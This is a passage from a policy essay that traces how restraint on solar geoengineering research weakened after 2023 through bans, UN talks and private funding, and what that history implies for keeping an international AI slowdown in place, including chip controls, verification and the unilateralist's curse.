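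Even ten countries may be too many. The engineer Douglas MacMartin, replying to Horton (2025) in *New Paper on US, China, and Big Geoengineering*, asked why the list included countries that do not make aircraft engines, which are harder to develop than airframes and harder to buy from a country that objects. In November 2026 the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reported a similar finding, also from Harvard, that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the planet's temperature. These conclusions weaken a common argument for research, that the world must prepare for a rogue deployment, although Keith and others who favour research helped reach them.

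A smaller programme would be easier to start. The stratosphere begins at a lower altitude near the poles, and Duffey and colleagues found in 2026 that existing aircraft could reach it there and produce some global cooling. But in a preprint, Kwesi Quagraine and colleagues found that this method could intensify drought in the Sahel, although their results were very uncertain.

Smith, Alberola and colleagues (2026), in *On the detectability by uninvolved parties of covert stratospheric aerosol injection programs*, worked out how much material a secret programme would have to release before it noticeably affected the climate of other countries. They then examined two ways civilians in those countries could discover it. Satellites that already monitor sulfur from individual sources on the ground could detect the plumes soon after injection, and observers could spot the fleet of high-altitude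 aircraft. Either method would expose a programme long before it changed anyone's climate, although small experiments would be easy to hide.

The satellite method detects sulfur, so it would miss particles like Stardust's. *Detectability of solid particle injections into the stratosphere* (2026) considers solar occultation instruments, which measure sunlight from orbit as it passes through the edge of the atmosphere, but it models 5 million tonnes of alumina or calcite a year, which is already a full-scale deployment. For a smaller release of solid particles, the aircraft would probably give earlier warning.

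So a company can raise money, do laboratory work and perhaps run small outdoor tests without much outside consent, and other people might never learn of the tests. But it would need the backing of a powerful state to deploy globally.

### Alameda

While private funding grew, local and national governments became less tolerant of outdoor work. In April 2024, researchers from the University of Washington began spraying sea salt from the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California. They were testing whether their sprayer produced particles of the right size for marine cloud brightening, and were not trying to alter any clouds.

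City officials learned of the experiment from the press and ordered a halt. The city's consultants found no measurable risk to health or the surrounding environment, but in June the council voted unanimously not to let the experiment resume. Much as in Sweden three years earlier, the people nearby had heard about the project late, and evidence that the test itself was harmless did not persuade them.

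Lawmakers were still citing the Alameda case in May 2026, when a House committee questioned the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The committee also cited a call from the Government Accountability Office for stronger federal oversight.

### Bans in American states

Legislators in 38 states have introduced 133 bills against solar geoengineering or weather modification since 2023, and three states (Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana) have adopted bans. Those counts come from a University of Houston Law Center report that Solar Geoengineering Updates (2026) summarised in July. Poulin counts only two bans, omitting Louisiana's.

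All three laws forbid releasing substances into the air for the purpose of changing the temperature, the weather or the intensity of sunlight. They cover research as well as deployment, however small the amount, and they also catch cloud seeding, an older practice meant to produce rain. Enforcement varies:

- Tennessee put its 2024 ban in the state's air-quality code, which its environment department administers.
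- Florida made a violation a felony in 2025, with up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000. Its environment department collects reports from the public, and airports must report aircraft that carry weather-modification equipment.
- Louisiana's environment department, under a law also passed in 2025, records residents' complaints and forwards them to the state's Air National Guard.

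A major reason for these laws was belief in "chemtrails", the idea that the white trails behind aircraft are chemicals that the government or someone else is secretly spraying. The trails are mostly ice, formed when water vapour in the exhaust freezes. The laws apply only to releases meant to change the weather or climate, so they do not affect ordinary air traffic, and residents who report trails overhead will still see them. None of the three states was known to be hosting a solar geoengineering experiment that a ban could stop.

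The laws could still matter later. They would block a university in Tennessee from running even a harmless test, while a company could take its balloons to another state, much as Make Sunsets left Mexico. Stardust's planned test might be legal in all three states, because the particles would stay inside the aircraft. The Houston paper proposes replacing bans with permits that require monitoring, transparency and public engagement, so that a state could approve a safe experiment and refuse a dangerous one.

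Opponents are now targeting companies directly. Three lawyers founded a group called The GeoFight in February 2026, and by July it was preparing a legal campaign against two solar geoengineering companies it had not named. The group has criticised Stardust's plans and linked the technology to chemtrail claims. Tucker Carlson and Marjorie Taylor Greene support it. But George David Banks, a former energy adviser to Donald Trump, has urged Republicans to fund research as an "insurance policy" that would allow fossil fuel use to continue for a time. Environmental opponents have long feared that solar geoengineering would be used in much this way.

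### Europe, Africa and the United Nations

European governments have objected on different grounds. In April 2026 the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states, called for a moratorium on deployment, citing risks to the climate, the environment, security and geopolitics. The EU's scientific advisers had reviewed the evidence and recommended something similar in 2024. The Council's call does not restrict research and carries no penalty, so it is an informal moratorium much like the 2010 biodiversity decision, though with a clearer target. A government that objects to specific risks can change its mind if research shows they are smaller than it thought, which is harder for a legislature worried about spraying that is not happening.

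Concern about security, which the Council mentioned, is growing. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) argues that states and companies increasingly pursue these technologies for strategic advantage while the rules lag behind. *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering* (Möller and Young) argues that researchers should stop assuming that countries would cooperate.

African governments have gone further than Europe. In 2023 the continent's environment ministers called for a global mechanism to prevent the use of solar geoengineering. In February 2024 they took that position to the UN Environment Assembly, where nearly all the world's governments set environmental priorities. Switzerland had proposed an expert group to examine the technology. African delegations, supported by Colombia, Mexico and some Pacific island states, wanted the text to endorse non-use, but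 the United States and others refused, and Switzerland withdrew its proposal. An earlier Swiss attempt failed in 2019, mainly because the United States and Saudi Arabia opposed it.

The collapse in 2024 produced neither the non-use agreement African ministers wanted nor an official body to study solar geoengineering. Some governments in hot countries have since begun to study it themselves. NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, set up a working group in 2026 to assess the risks and draft a governance framework. The Climate Vulnerable Forum, which represents 74 countries, was recruiting someone that summer to brief its members on the technology without advocating it.

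## What the case implies for keeping an AI slowdown in place

In March 2023 Jeffrey Heninger, of the research group AI Impacts, published a case study of solar geoengineering as evidence that people can refrain from building a valuable technology. Eight days earlier the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, had published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading laboratory did so.

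Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) estimates that stratospheric aerosol injection would bring worldwide benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, about a thousand times its direct cost. Any single actor stood to gain much less. Heninger estimated a large country's net gain at around $10 billion a year, thought a coastal city could protect itself at least as cheaply with levees, and judged the gain to an oil company marginal. In Heninger's account, large countries held back because they wanted outdoor experiments first and opponents had prevented those experiments.

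Heninger drew four lessons, and events since 2023 have treated them differently:

- Preventing research can prevent deployment. Nobody has deployed solar geoengineering, so this may still be true. But nobody has the aircraft either, which would explain the lack of deployment just as well.
- A high-status scientist can break a taboo. Heninger meant Paul Crutzen, whose 2006 essay preceded a rise from one or two papers a year to more than fifty by 2009. Since 2023, official bodies such as Britain's ARIA have lent the subject respectability in much the same way.
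- Scientific consensus affects who gets funding. This still describes many government agencies, but Stardust's investors and the hedge-fund philanthropists went ahead without a consensus. Of the four lessons, this one has aged worst.
- Small groups of advocates can block individual projects. Local opposition stopped the Alameda experiment in 2024. However, Talati observes that similar work advances in less visible settings while public experiments meet resistance, so blocking one project may teach the next team to keep quiet.

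A follow-up, AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, compares the case with nuclear power and with trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. AI Impacts doubts that a taboo would work as well in AI, where many people have already invested their careers. Its largest reservation is that in all three cases it isn't clear who could have captured the benefits, so perhaps nobody was very tempted.

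Three cases are a small sample, but Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, thinks there are many more. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Maas notes that governments pursued or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States also gave up a plan to protect its radio communications by putting half a billion copper needles into orbit. People undercount such cases because unbuilt technologies get little attention, and because they later assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

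Maas is still cautious about AI because past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to build and earned nothing along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Those conditions are weaker or missing in AI. The count of past cases can also be too high. Solar geoengineering looked like a fairly secure example of restraint in 2022 but looks less secure now, and other cases might also turn out to be delays rather than lasting restraint.

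### How AI differs

Few people have written about what the changes since 2023 mean for AI, so most of the comparisons below are inferences from the two histories. The others come from named sources.

Opponents of solar geoengineering could intervene at four stages, from publishing to deployment. AI is too large and well funded for editors or grant committees to hold back, and it has no close equivalent of the outdoor experiment, which a town or a launch company could refuse to host. But AI does have a bottleneck in its chip supply. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, points out in a 2026 essay on restraint that the most capable systems need huge numbers of specialised chips. The supply of these chips depends heavily on a few companies, such as ASML, which makes the machines that print them, and TSMC, which manufactures them.

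AI also offers much larger commercial rewards than solar geoengineering. Stardust can earn money only if a government eventually buys its system, while AI companies can sell each new model as they develop it. The solar geoengineering awards that Chalmin lists for 2025 come to about €127 million. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital investment that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That total is nearly 3,000 times larger, though not all of it was for AI. Nobody has had to ask solar geoengineers to give up income they already have or confidently expect, but anyone who wants to restrain AI has to persuade companies to do that.

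Restraint gets harder to maintain over time in both fields. Warming makes solar geoengineering more tempting over decades, but the pressure in AI builds faster because programmers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. A pause would probably slow this progress, since researchers would have fewer chips to experiment on, but AI that does AI research could speed it up again.

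The same trend increases the number of capable actors. At most ten states could run a large programme of stratospheric aerosol injection, and AI Impacts notes that aircraft prices are not falling as quickly as computer prices. Only a few companies can train the most capable AI systems today, but the number of actors able to train a system of any fixed capability keeps growing.

Breaches of an AI slowdown would also be harder to recognise than solar geoengineering. A large data centre is as hard to hide as a fleet of high-altitude aircraft, but AI Impacts warns that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Work on better algorithms is even less visible.

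### The unilateralist's curse

The number of actors matters because any one of them can break the restraint. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, any of twenty countries could cool the planet with sulfate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, cooling the planet by almost a degree. Every country makes an honest, unbiased estimate of what is best for everyone, but the most optimistic estimate determines the outcome.

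If each of *N* actors goes ahead with probability *p*, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose that each actor independently has a 2% chance of going ahead in a given year. Nobody has measured the real figure. The chance that at least one goes ahead that year is about 10% with 5 actors and about 64% with 50. If each year is also independent of the last, the chance that at least one of 5 actors goes ahead within ten years is also about 64%.

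In practice, actors influence one another. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) doubts that a single city would start cooling the planet over the world's objections, because countries usually settle such matters through long negotiations in which they share what they know. But Armstrong expects the unilateralist's curse to apply most strongly to new, poorly regulated technologies that carry a small chance of disaster, and names future AI as an example.

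Actors can also learn from other people's inaction. The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* describes scientists who must each decide whether to publish a risky paper. A scientist's choice only matters if everyone else stays silent, and their silence is a reason to think that publishing is a bad idea. In one example, each of 15 scientists has a private impression that is right 75% of the time. If those who favour publishing reason this way, each publishes with a probability of only about 15%, and the chance that someone publishes a harmful paper falls from 99% to about 43%. That is still high, and a majority vote would do much better.

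In a race, the dependence makes things worse. Carlsmith imagines a country that expects a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) before its rival does, 60% if the rival builds it first, and 10% if both go slowly. The country has good reason to hold back if its rival does, but may rush if its rival rushes. One breach could therefore cause others, and the formula gives only the chance of the first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a formal model to show that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest if the harm to it from an uncontrolled superintelligence would outweigh its expected gain from supremacy. The paper finds limited room for such a moratorium at present, though perhaps more than before.

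The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. When any one of many parties can block a project, the most pessimistic party decides, and too little gets done. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a treaty that every signatory must ratify. Outdoor solar geoengineering experiments probably had this problem, since so many parties could stop one. Deployment is exposed to the ordinary curse, in which any one party can go ahead alone. A single rule for both would probably be too strict about experiments or too lax about deployment.

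### Barring deployment while allowing research

Duncan McLaren and Olaf Corry, who followed the failed 2024 talks at the UN Environment Assembly, want to treat deployment and research separately. In *The global conversation about solar geoengineering just changed* (2024), they report that almost every country involved seemed to regard deployment as illegitimate, but that countries disagreed about research. The United States wanted scientific results before any discussion of rules, while many developing countries feared that research without rules would make the technology acceptable. In a later article in Science, McLaren and Corry (2025) suggest that governments first agree not to deploy, which might then allow them to coordinate research responsibly. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement would be much stricter, because it would also restrict research.

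Their account suggests that a slowdown is vulnerable if it depends on great powers. Russia, China and India did not actively support a reference to non-use, and one delegate thought the United States wanted to protect a technological lead. The countries most opposed to solar geoengineering included some, such as Fiji and Pakistan, that are very vulnerable to climate change and have little power to stop anyone else. AI could easily divide countries in the same way, with great powers withholding support for a slowdown and some of its strongest supporters having little power to enforce it.

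The line between research and deployment would be harder to draw in AI. A small outdoor geoengineering experiment cannot cool the planet, but a company that trains a dangerous AI system for research already has that system and can copy it or use it internally without releasing it. AI Impacts also doubts that limits on deployment would do much to slow progress towards dangerous AI. A limit would therefore have to apply before deployment, to the computing power used in training or to what a system can do. Such a limit would still obstruct some safety research, because researchers need capable systems to study.

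### Two proposals from 2026

Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could use chip controls to prevent dangerous AI development for at least a few years. Pauses lasting decades look doubtful, mainly because countries can't easily check whether others have stopped working on algorithms. Close enough surveillance might catch such work, but it would be frightening in itself, and enforcement could concentrate power in the hands of whoever controls it.

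Restarting AI development after a pause is also difficult. Within one country, a regulator can read a company's confidential safety case and approve the next step. An international regulator would employ people from rival countries, and each government would expect its secrets to leak, perhaps to a hidden project. Carlsmith would rather have standards that apply at every new level of capability than a single pause after which the race resumes.

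The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a slowdown by way of a detailed scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, summarises the agreement. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, use sales records to find existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side could audit. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. Companies would continue to train and sell AI below a capability ceiling that the two countries would raise together. The countries would stop raising it in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

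The planners assume that each side will cheat as much as it can. They estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Once a hidden project can win, the agreement no longer protects anyone. The history of arms control is another reason not to rely on such a deal for long. Russia and the United States kept their nuclear treaties going for decades, but tensions over Ukraine led to the suspension of the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The scenario also assumes an unusually wise American government. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, told Axios in *First look* that it was worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that would probably not listen.

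In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a think tank. IFP recommends that the United States use its existing dialogue with China to prepare ways to verify an agreement.

### Limits on AI in late 2026

No government has yet imposed a general AI slowdown, and companies' commitments are mostly about managing risk. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The deadline carries out part of a voluntary accord signed with President Trump in September. An auditor might find problems that lead a company to slow down, but neither commitment requires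 it to.

Government orders have more force. According to the advocacy group ARI (2026), the Trump administration was regularly preventing companies from releasing their most advanced models by August, using criteria it had not specified. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. These orders restrict release, so a company can keep training and using a model it cannot sell. They rely on a distinction like the one McLaren and Corry draw between research and deployment, but that distinction offers less protection in AI.

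Three American states have passed laws on the safety frameworks of leading AI developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with rules elsewhere, finds that governments still disagree on key definitions and what the rules should cover. Congress is considering several bills but had passed none of the main ones by early December. One draft, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. That limit would be an AI slowdown in the full sense, but most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start after passage.

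### Objections to drawing lessons from this case

Solar geoengineering is a single case, and an unusually hard one to interpret. It had no customers, no aircraft and only modest gains for any single country, so restraint may have survived mostly because everyone gave up little by holding back. In that case, it offers almost no evidence about whether governments could restrain an industry that invests hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The weakening since 2023 is slightly more informative. A few donors, one British agency and one start-up were enough to loosen the restraint, with far less money at stake than in AI. An AI slowdown might still last, because it could rest on law and inspections, which the informal moratorium on solar geoengineering never had.

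Lifting a restraint may also be the right decision. Heninger judged the risks of solar geoengineering to be much smaller than those of unchecked climate change, and anyone who agrees could see the growth in research since 2023 as a correction. For AI, Carlsmith offers a rough test for when to end a slowdown. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. If safe superintelligence could remove both dangers, another year of delay would have to lower the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to be worthwhile, depending on the weight given to future generations. Carlsmith expects the first few years of a slowdown to pass that test easily and is less sure about later decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, considering only people alive today, argues for a delay of a few years at most.
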